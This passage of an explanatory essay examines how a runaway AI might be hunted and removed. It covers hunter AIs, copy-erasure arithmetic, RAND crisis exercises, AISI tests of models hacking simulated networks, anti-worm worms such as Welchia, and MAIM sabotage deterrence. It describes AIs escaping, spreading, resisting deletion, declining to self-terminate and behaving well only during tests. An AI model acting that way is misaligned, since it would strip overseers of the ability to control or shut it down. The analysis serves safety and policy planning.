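A hunter might have much more computing power than the AI it is hunting. Vermeer points out that a runaway AI would probably have to steal its computing power from many different devices, overcoming their defences, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. This advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable in practice.

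The hunter could have far more computing power than the runaway AI. If the runaway AI took over 100,000 ordinary computers, each able to do 10¹² operations per second, it would have about as much power as 100 H100s, the 2022 GPU used in the earlier calculation of how long removal would last. A hunter with 100,000 H100s would have about 1,000 times as much. Stolen machines are also harder to use together, since they are linked by slow connections and their owners may switch them off.

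Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. If so, a shortage of hardware would handicap it.

But the hunter's advantage depends on the AI not having a data centre of its own. If the AI took over 10,000 of those H100s, the advantage would shrink from about 1,000:1 to about 9:1. An AI as well connected as the one in Vermeer's scenario might well manage this, and an AI that escaped from its developer would start out in a data centre. The advantage is therefore greatest if people release the hunter early, when they are least likely to understand the threat.

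### Erasing copies faster than they spread

Even a hunter that wins almost every encounter may not win overall. Suppose that the runaway AI has 10,000 running copies, that the hunter erases 90 percent of them each day, and that each survivor then makes one new copy. Every day leaves

0.1 × 2 = 0.2

times as many copies as the day before, and after six days the expected number is below one. If each survivor makes nine new copies instead, the multiplier is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the hunter makes no progress at all. In general, if the hunter erases a fraction *r* of the copies and the survivors multiply by *g*, the number falls only if

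(1 − *r*) × *g* < 1.

The digital vermin could help the hunter, even though they don't erase anything. If they used up enough computing power to cut the AI's growth from tenfold to twofold, a hunter that had been making no progress would win within a week. But on shared machines, the vermin would slow the hunter too.

The calculation assumes that the hunter can reach every copy. Suppose five copies remain on machines with no internet connection, and the hunter deletes itself once it can't find any more. If somebody reconnects those machines and the copies double every day, there will be more than 10,000 again after 11 days. A hunter that kept running could remove them much sooner, but it would then be a guardian AI without a fixed term.

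### How the alternatives compare

Vermeer's other two options are an electromagnetic pulse, which Turchin and colleagues also discussed, and an internet shutdown. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions in space to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong enough pulse. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would require control over network companies in many countries, or over the 12 organisations that run the root of its naming system, nine of which are based in the United States. A capable AI might still find other routes, and a shutdown would only contain it.

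Vermeer concludes that tool AI appears more likely to work than either of these, and would do less damage to the systems people depend on. But he calls it highly speculative, and expects that no existing technical tool would reliably defeat an AI that had spread worldwide. The comparison favours tool AI partly because nobody has built it. Engineers know enough about nuclear explosions and internet routing for Vermeer to list specific reasons why those options would fail, but tool AI is still only a list of requirements, so its specific flaws are harder to identify.

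He suggests using hunting software first, then an internet shutdown to limit the AI's spread, and the pulse as a last resort. The first two would conflict, because a hunter that travels through the internet can't reach new machines after a shutdown, and its operators might no longer be able to send it orders, including the order to stop.

Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Planning would also weaken his reason for choosing a narrow set of options, since governments that already had an agreement could act together quickly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain an AI.

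### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Vermeer assumes that people already know they are facing a runaway AI. RAND tested how officials and analysts might act before they know this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025 and reported that October. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

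In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread worldwide, and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The participants' preferred responses depended on who they thought was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a runaway AI was, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. These responses were often incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

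A few measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Releasing a hunter isn't one of them. A program that broke into Chinese computers during the first week would look like an American attack, and China might retaliate even if it had been about to offer help. The condition of acceptance could fail because of a mistake about who was responsible, even if the hunter worked perfectly.

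In the second half of all four runs, participants wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for a means of counterattack and a channel, set up in advance, for discussing runaway AI with China. Many thought that once an AI had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, a hunter's operators couldn't be sure that their orders would reach it or that its reports were genuine.

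These are the judgements of 50 people about a scenario that RAND wrote. They show that there would be demand for a hunter in such a crisis and that decision-makers might want to use it before they could identify its target, but they can't show whether a counterattack would succeed. The exercise was also easier than reality in one respect, because after a week the organisers told the participants who was responsible, and the participants could trust the answer.

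### What AI can already break into

When Vermeer wrote in November 2025, the hacking ability that both programs need was largely an assumption. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have since made it much more plausible. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

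AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which also solved a second network called "Cooling Tower". In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

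| Reported | Network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
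| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Irregular, another evaluator, found a similar jump on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

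AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the Zero Energy test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The network was small, some of its standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before.

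A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. The low cost helps a hunter that has to enter thousands of networks, but it also makes Vermeer's advantage in computing power less decisive, because a runaway AI could carry out many break-ins with fairly little hardware.

Similar skills also spread to models that anyone can download. In tests from July 2026, AISI found that the best of these were four to five months behind the leading models on individual hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder notes that the gap was wider on whole networks. If the lag stays this short, a government whose hunting software could break into almost anything would soon face runaway AIs that could do the same.

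Besides breaking in, a hunter must obtain computing power, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. The published evidence on these skills is less direct. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models spontaneously showed harmful behaviour of this kind. The company networks don't test these skills, because a model solves a network by gaining control of it and doesn't have to install itself anywhere.

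A perfect score over 12 runs is also compatible with a high failure rate. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score. Even a model that succeeded 99 percent of the time would fail in about 100 of 10,000 networks, any of which could contain a copy of the AI.

The tests provide no evidence that an AI could defeat another AI that was defending itself. The Last Ones had no active defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took more than five hours, and its typical solution took about 15. A runaway AI that noticed a hunter breaking in could use those hours to repair the weakness, move its weights to other machines or attack the data centre running the hunter.

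## Computer worms that deleted other worms and then themselves

Nobody has yet released a hunter/killer AI, but programmers have released *worms*, much simpler programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone having to open them. Programmers wrote several of these to remove other worms, and one, Welchia, was also programmed to delete itself on a fixed date.

### Creeper and Reaper

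In 1971, Bob Thomas of the American research company BBN wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved by itself between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself instead of just moving. Reaper, a program also usually credited to Tomlinson, travelled through the same network and deleted the copies.

Creeper was easy to remove because Reaper's author knew exactly what to look for, the network was small, the target computers all ran the same operating system, and nobody was trying to keep Creeper running. The usual accounts describe how Reaper removed Creeper but not how Reaper itself ended, so it is a precedent only for removing another program.

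### What Welchia did

Welchia, also called Nachi, came much closer to the whole plan. An unknown programmer released it in August 2003. By then, administrators had been arguing about "good worms" for years. *The Welchia Worm* (Bransfield, 2003) summarises the case for them, which is that a well-designed worm would find a weakness in a computer, repair it without doing harm, move to the next computer, and delete itself when finished. Opponents asked who would write the repairs, who would make sure they broke nothing else, and how anyone would keep the worm inside the network it was meant for.

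Welchia targeted a worm called Blaster. On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows and published a patch, but many owners didn't install it. Blaster began to spread through the flaw on 11 August and infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. Symantec, a maker of antivirus software, counted 572,458 infected internet addresses. Somebody on a security mailing list asked whether a worm could patch all these machines, and one of the first replies warned that this would break several laws. Welchia appeared on 18 August.

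Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster, and through one other. According to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, it then deleted Blaster if it was present, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It also searched for more computers to enter. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, a notice from the time, and Bransfield both give 1 January 2004 as the date on which Welchia would delete itself.

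### The outages

Most of the damage came from the search. Each copy sent a short message to every address in a block of 65,536 to find which ones belonged to working computers. A thousand infected computers in one organisation would together send about 66 million of these messages.

An official in Kentucky told CBS News that Welchia did little harm to a PC itself but could make it too slow to use. The worm affected hundreds, possibly thousands, of the state's computers, including some that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support. At Vancouver airport, Air Canada passengers queued to check in manually. In September, Welchia reached the system that the US State Department uses to screen visa applicants. Naraine (2003), in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, reports that the outage lasted a few hours and did not damage the system.

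According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs nearly to a standstill, even though Blaster had never got into the Navy's network. The Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster, but the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia got in.

Other reports made this sound worse. Weaver (2003), a computer security researcher, passed on a claim that three quarters of the network was unusable. The figure of 50,000 PCs suggests it was about half, since the network had 96,815 users at the time. IT World Canada reported that the Navy had corrected earlier statements that the network was taken offline, and had said the worm affected only the unclassified part.

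### Welchia and the seven conditions

Welchia could delete Blaster from the machines it reached, but it is hard to tell how much difference this made. Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for roughly four days as people patched or disconnected their computers. When Symantec first described Welchia, it estimated that Blaster was already spreading at about 15 percent of its peak rate.

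Welchia *identified* Blaster by looking for a file with a particular name, so a version that used another name would presumably have escaped. Welchia entered any vulnerable machine it found, even if that machine had never had Blaster.

Welchia clearly failed on *restraint*. Besides causing outages, it left an opening on infected computers through which someone else could send them instructions. Its repair was also unreliable. Bransfield reports Microsoft's finding that Welchia didn't properly check which version of Windows it was patching, so the patch didn't always install correctly. When it didn't, the computer remained vulnerable, and the failed installation could prevent a later one from working.

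Welchia also failed to remove every copy of Blaster. A year after the outbreak, researchers monitoring a 256th of all internet addresses still detected Blaster on roughly 90,000 small networks over two months. They hadn't seen it on 73 percent of these networks during the original outbreak, so the surviving copies had apparently spread to new computers. Microsoft's own removal tool didn't eliminate Blaster either. The company published it in January 2004 and said it had cleaned 8 million computers, but the researchers saw little change. Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

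Welchia's lasting effect depended more on patching the flaw than on deleting Blaster. In its first hours, Blaster doubled about every nine minutes. At that rate, a single missed copy would become 100,000 in about two and a half hours if enough computers were still vulnerable. Deleting Blaster without repairing the flaw would therefore have gained very little time.

Self-termination was the easiest part to program, because Welchia only had to compare the computer's clock with a date. Both accounts of the date come from 2003, so they describe the program's design and can't confirm that every copy deleted itself. A copy on a computer with the wrong clock could have lasted longer. The date also applied only to that version. In early 2004, somebody released Nachi.B, which removed files left by a different worm, MyDoom. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* reported about 70,000 additional sources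 of scanning traffic within two days. Another version had an end date of 1 June 2004 or 120 days after it started running, whichever came first.

*Acceptance* failed almost immediately. Symantec raised its threat rating for Welchia from 2 to 4 and complained that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Weaver thought the Navy's experience should end the idea of defensive worms, but three years later *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) was still arguing against people who proposed them. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that nobody can shut down a self-spreading repair once they discover a fault in it. He also argued in *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier, 2005) that patching is fundamentally a human problem. This fits what happened with Blaster, since most of the machines that stayed infected belonged to people who didn't know or didn't care.

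Welchia was also hard to remove. Bransfield traced an outbreak at a government organisation to one laptop whose owner had just returned from a business trip. He disconnected it around midnight, checked the records and concluded that no other machine was infected. By eight the next morning at least two more were, and soon afterwards a colleague found another six. The staff had to shut down every workstation and file server in the operations centre, then run the removal tools on each machine whether or not it seemed infected. Bransfield had good records of a fairly small network and still missed copies of the worm. Finding every copy of an AI is much harder (see "Proving that an AI has been deleted").

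### Hajime and BrickerBot

A *botnet* is a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely. In 2016, criminals used one called Mirai to take over badly secured cameras, routers and video recorders, then flood websites with traffic. Two anonymous programmers tried to keep such devices out of botnets, one by occupying them and the other by disabling them.

Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, infected the same kinds of devices as Mirai and then closed several of the routes Mirai could use to infect them. It displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Researchers found no means of attacking websites in Hajime, but its author could have added one later, because Hajime could download new parts. The devices' owners had to trust a stranger who had taken control without their permission.

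The protection also disappeared whenever a device restarted, because Hajime ran only in the device's temporary memory. The device was then vulnerable again, and either Hajime or Mirai might reach it first. Restarting a device was an easy way to remove Hajime, but Hajime, like a guardian AI, could protect the device only by staying on it or coming back.

BrickerBot destroyed the devices' software so that they stopped working, in some cases permanently. The security company Radware discovered it in April 2017, after recording 1,895 attacks on one of its decoy devices in four days. BrickerBot's author, who called himself the Janitor, announced his retirement that December and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices. That number is hard to verify, because attacks on a decoy don't show how many real devices BrickerBot disabled, and a disabled device can't send data about what disabled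 it.

BrickerBot's effect on a single device could last much longer than Hajime's, since a broken camera can't join a botnet. But its owner might replace it with the same vulnerable model. Owners also lost their property, although most had done nothing worse than buy a badly secured product. BrickerBot is therefore a small version of burning all GPUs, with the same conflict between lasting effect and restraint. The campaign ended because its author gave it up, not because the program detected that its work was done.

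### The Emotet uninstaller

Police have since removed harmful programs with much less disruption. Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, such as programs that lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its *command servers*, the computers that sent instructions to infected machines. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police replaced the Emotet program on the servers with their own file, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine update.

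The file immediately cut the criminals off from the infected computers, but it wasn't due to remove itself and Emotet's settings until 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed it for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the delay gave administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. Someone who had examined the file earlier wrongly reported the date as 25 March, because the program counts months from zero.

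The uninstaller also removed less than its name suggests. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) reports that it stopped Emotet from starting automatically but didn't remove other files or any malware that Emotet had already installed. According to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, Malwarebytes found that the uninstaller tried to move the Emotet file and failed. The leftover file hardly mattered to most victims because it no longer did anything, but an inactive copy of an AI's weights would matter a great deal.

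It isn't clear what share of the infections the operation removed. The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million addresses that appeared to have been infected at some time between April 2020 and January 2021. WaterISAC put the number of remaining infections at roughly one million, and German police said they had redirected more than 50,000 systems to their own servers. The figures differ partly because the first counts addresses, and one computer can have several over nine months.

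PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence* reported that Emotet was gone. In November 2021, less than seven months after the uninstall date, researchers found another botnet installing a new version of it. The police had seized servers and arrested two suspects, but somebody still had what they needed to rebuild Emotet.

### The PlugX removal

PlugX was a program for spying on computers. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a group of hackers to develop the version they used against targets in the United States, Europe and Asia. In September 2023, as Courthouse News reports, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled it, and French police had taken over the system by July 2024. PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, so the police only had to send it.

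The FBI tested the command beforehand and confirmed that it worked, didn't otherwise affect a computer's normal functions, and didn't collect the owner's files. According to The Record, the FBI had spent months identifying infected American computers. From August 2024, a federal court issued nine warrants that allowed the deletion, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced the operation that month and said it had removed PlugX from approximately 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI informed the owners through their internet providers.

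Most of Welchia's damage came from searching for computers, which control of the server made unnecessary. PlugX contacted the server by itself, so nobody had to send millions of messages to find it or break into computers that didn't have it. A network without PlugX would not have noticed the operation, whereas the Navy did notice Welchia. But a computer that was switched off throughout the operation couldn't receive the command, and the figure of 4,258 doesn't include machines the FBI missed.

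Testing made restraint much more likely. PlugX was a fixed program, so the FBI could try the command on its own computers and expect the same result on other people's. Welchia's author may have tested the worm too, but could hardly have reproduced thousands of copies searching a busy network at once.

The warrants made the operation easier to accept because they limited it to a particular program, country and period, and the computers' owners knew who was responsible. The legal basis for the Emotet operation had been less certain, as Hasherezade and Segura point out. The American court document emphasised that foreign police, not the FBI, had put the file on a server abroad. A warrant also gave the PlugX operation an end date that didn't depend on the program. But it couldn't give the FBI authority over computers in other countries, so a warrant wouldn't solve the problem for an AI that has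 to remove its rivals worldwide.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The end date was the simplest part of both Welchia and the Emotet uninstaller, but it should not be expected to be as simple for an AI. Welchia was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004. Blaster was still active on many computers then, but Welchia could not consider whether deleting itself was a good idea. An AI with the goal of eliminating Blaster would have had an obvious reason to stay. The worms show that a programmer can easily write an end date, but they provide no evidence about whether a system that understands its task would follow one.

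Their targets were also passive. Blaster didn't hide from Welchia, change its file name or patch the flaw it had come in through to keep Welchia out. Such programs adapted only when people rewrote them. In 2004, a German teenager released the Netsky worm, some versions of which removed two other worms, Bagle and MyDoom. The rivalry between the worms' authors led to many new versions, and by June there were about 29 of Netsky, 28 of Bagle and 10 of MyDoom. An AI might make such changes itself, in minutes instead of days.

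Human operators have also tried to resist removal. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, hackers backed by the Chinese state tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting their botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The botnet's programs followed commands from whoever controlled the servers, and the Emotet and PlugX operations relied on this too. With a runaway AI, there may be no server to seize and no deletion command that it would follow, so the gentlest method of removal is the least likely to be available.

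Testing an AI would also be less reliable. Even Welchia checked for a connection to a Microsoft website before it started, which Bransfield interprets as a way to avoid running in a closed laboratory. Researchers could get around this simple check by imitating the website. An AI, however, might recognise a test from many small clues and behave well only until the test was over.

Some of the differences favour AI. A capable AI could measure the traffic it caused and slow down, whereas Welchia couldn't detect that it was overwhelming the Navy's network. Large AI models are also much harder to copy than worms. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, copying Welchia, which was about 10 kilobytes long, takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while copying one terabyte of weights takes more than two hours. Large models can run only on suitable hardware, so a search for running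 copies could leave out most of the home computers and cameras where worms survived. But a search for all copies would have to include ordinary storage, where somebody might keep the weights without running them, and an AI's helper programs could be as small as Welchia.

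## States that sabotage each other's AI projects

An American warrant could not authorize the removal of an AI in China, and the Chinese government might treat the removal as an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate them. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

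### The parallel with nuclear deterrence

A state that built a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work) might get everybody killed if it lost control of it. If it kept control and no other state had one, it might be able to overpower every other state. Other states therefore have a reason to stop a project to build one, whether or not they expect the builder to keep control.

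MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the prospect of sabotage will similarly discourage states from racing to superintelligence. But under MAIM, states sabotage a project before it succeeds rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who carried out the sabotage.

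Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on each side keeping the ability to disarm the other with a first strike. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side having that ability. He seems right, and the difference affects how long a state can safely wait. A nuclear power that waited could still retaliate later, but under MAIM, a state that waits too long may find that the other side's AI can block any attack.

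### From espionage to missiles

States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the extreme, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over the United States. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

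Hendrycks and Khoja expect dangerous conflict over superintelligence with or without MAIM, and say their measures would make it more predictable. States would discuss in advance which projects would provoke which response, and agree on inspections. They would avoid protecting their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a race. If they also built the data centres far from cities, an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which could presumably let a state halt a project without attacking it.

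Under MAIM, governments do the removing, so there is no protector AI that must destroy itself afterwards. But a state that built a protector AI to disable everyone else's systems would be making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to stop.

### A promise of self-termination as a game

Suppose State A is building an AI to remove every other AI, including State B's, and promises that its AI will then destroy itself. State B can attack the project now or wait. If it waits, State A's AI removes State B's AIs, and State A then keeps its promise or breaks it. The payoffs below are invented and range from 0, the worst result for a state, to 100, the best.

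| What happens | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| State B attacks | 40 | 50 |
| State B waits, and State A keeps its promise | 80 | 80 |
| State B waits, and State A breaks its promise | 100 | 0 |

Once State B has lost its AI, State A gets 100 by breaking the promise and only 80 by keeping it. State B can predict this, so it attacks and gets 50 instead of 0. State A ends up with 40 and State B with 50, although each could have had 80 if State A had been able to commit to keeping the promise.

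State A might still keep its promise, either because its government doesn't want to dominate anyone or because the AI will end itself whatever the government wants. Let *p* be the probability that State B assigns to this. Waiting is then worth

80*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 80*p*,

so State B waits only if *p* is above 50/80, or 62.5 percent. At 60 percent, it attacks a state that it thinks is probably telling the truth.

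That threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because several things must all be true. If State B is 90 percent sure that State A means what it says, 80 percent sure that State A will still mean it after winning, and 85 percent sure that the AI will work as designed, then *p* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 61 percent, which is below the threshold, so State B attacks.

State B may prefer to attack even if it is certain that State A's AI will self-terminate. The payoff of 80 for a kept promise assumes that both states lose about equally. But if State A's AI destroys State B's chips and then only itself, State A still has its own chips and can train another model. If that leaves State B with a payoff of 45, it prefers to attack. To avoid this, State A would have to give up its own means of building AI too.

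Fear of the attack can also make a sincere State A behave badly. Suppose State A gets a payoff of 60 if it uses its AI early against the weapons State B would attack with. Holding back gives it 80 if State B waits and 40 if State B attacks. If State A thinks an attack is more than 50 percent likely, it does better by moving first. State B knows this, so it has less reason to wait.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also imply that racing makes war between great powers more likely. Those reasons are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first.

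### Making the promise believable

Hendrycks and Khoja think assurances are nearly worthless here because Russia, for example, would take no comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest are more hopeful in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), but they agree that a promise is hard to believe if everyone is certain the state making it will gain overwhelming power.

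One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. For instance, a government that makes its promise in public loses its reputation if it breaks it. In the game, State A gains 20 by breaking its promise, so any penalty above 20 would be enough to deter it. But Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that dominates the world. Other states punish a promise-breaker in their later dealings with it, and a dominant state might no longer need anything from them. The government may also change, or the same leaders may want different things once they have that power.

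Patell and Guest's other method is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to threaten its adversaries' survival later. Self-termination would be part of such a guarantee, but it would happen after State B had lost its AI, and State B needs the guarantee while it can still attack.

Delaney considers giving American AI models a rule that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build an AI without this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a limit. The models also could not self-terminate, because they would have to keep blocking such attempts indefinitely.

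Uncertainty about the AI's power helps. Suppose State B thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that State A's AI will work at all, and that it keeps 90 if the AI fails. With *p* at just 30 percent, waiting is worth

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 = 57,

which is better than attacking. Patell and Guest accordingly expect restraint to be easier to demonstrate while adversaries have realistic doubts about what AI can do. But the doubts would shrink as the project advanced. An impressive demonstration of the AI, which might help its builders win over their own government, could persuade a foreign one to attack.

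### Deciding when to attack

MAIM needs a red line, a point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with MAD, where a nuclear launch is unmistakable. An AI project can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human involvement. They add that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. If talks don't make a state's limits clear, rivals will learn them from its first acts of sabotage.

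A vague red line can deter a state that knows it is near the line, but it is less useful if rivals can't see what that state is doing. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, an intelligence recursion is about the last point at which anyone could respond, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. The essay also finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to pressure states into accepting inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

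In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute the danger to the race itself, not to MAIM. Their reply is only partly convincing. States might misjudge each other's progress in any race, but a mistake is more likely to cause a war if both have already announced that they will attack.

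A protector AI would be especially hard for other states to judge. Before anyone used it, it might look like any other advanced model that was good at hacking. State B would have to rely on spies for evidence of what State A intended, and those spies might also report that State A didn't trust its own AI to stop.

MAIM also depends on the speed of AI progress, and works best if progress is slow enough for a rival to notice but fast enough to frighten it. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no state would gain complete power at a single moment. The two criticisms can't both be right, but either would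 weaken the case for MAIM.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether a faster race is good. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might shorten the dangerous period in which nobody knows what the others have. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes developers careless. He also warns that a state could feel compelled to attack if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller adds that such a belief could cause an attack even if it was false.

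### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could train models across many sites or move underground, and rebuild what they lost.

According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in the 72-day training run calculated earlier, the run would take about 81 days. The essay's author took part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either, though the author acknowledges that the sample was small.

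Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is poor, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Guarding against all this would take so much time and money that the project might fall behind. Their case is good for the near future, but it weakens as developers need fewer chips to train an equally capable model. In a response under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be a co-author of the original proposal suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated so that each stays vulnerable to the others.

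Another objection, from Rehman and colleagues, applies even if the sabotage works. A threatened state loses its project whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. Those measures would do much more harm to the racing state, but they could also turn a dispute over data centres into a war.

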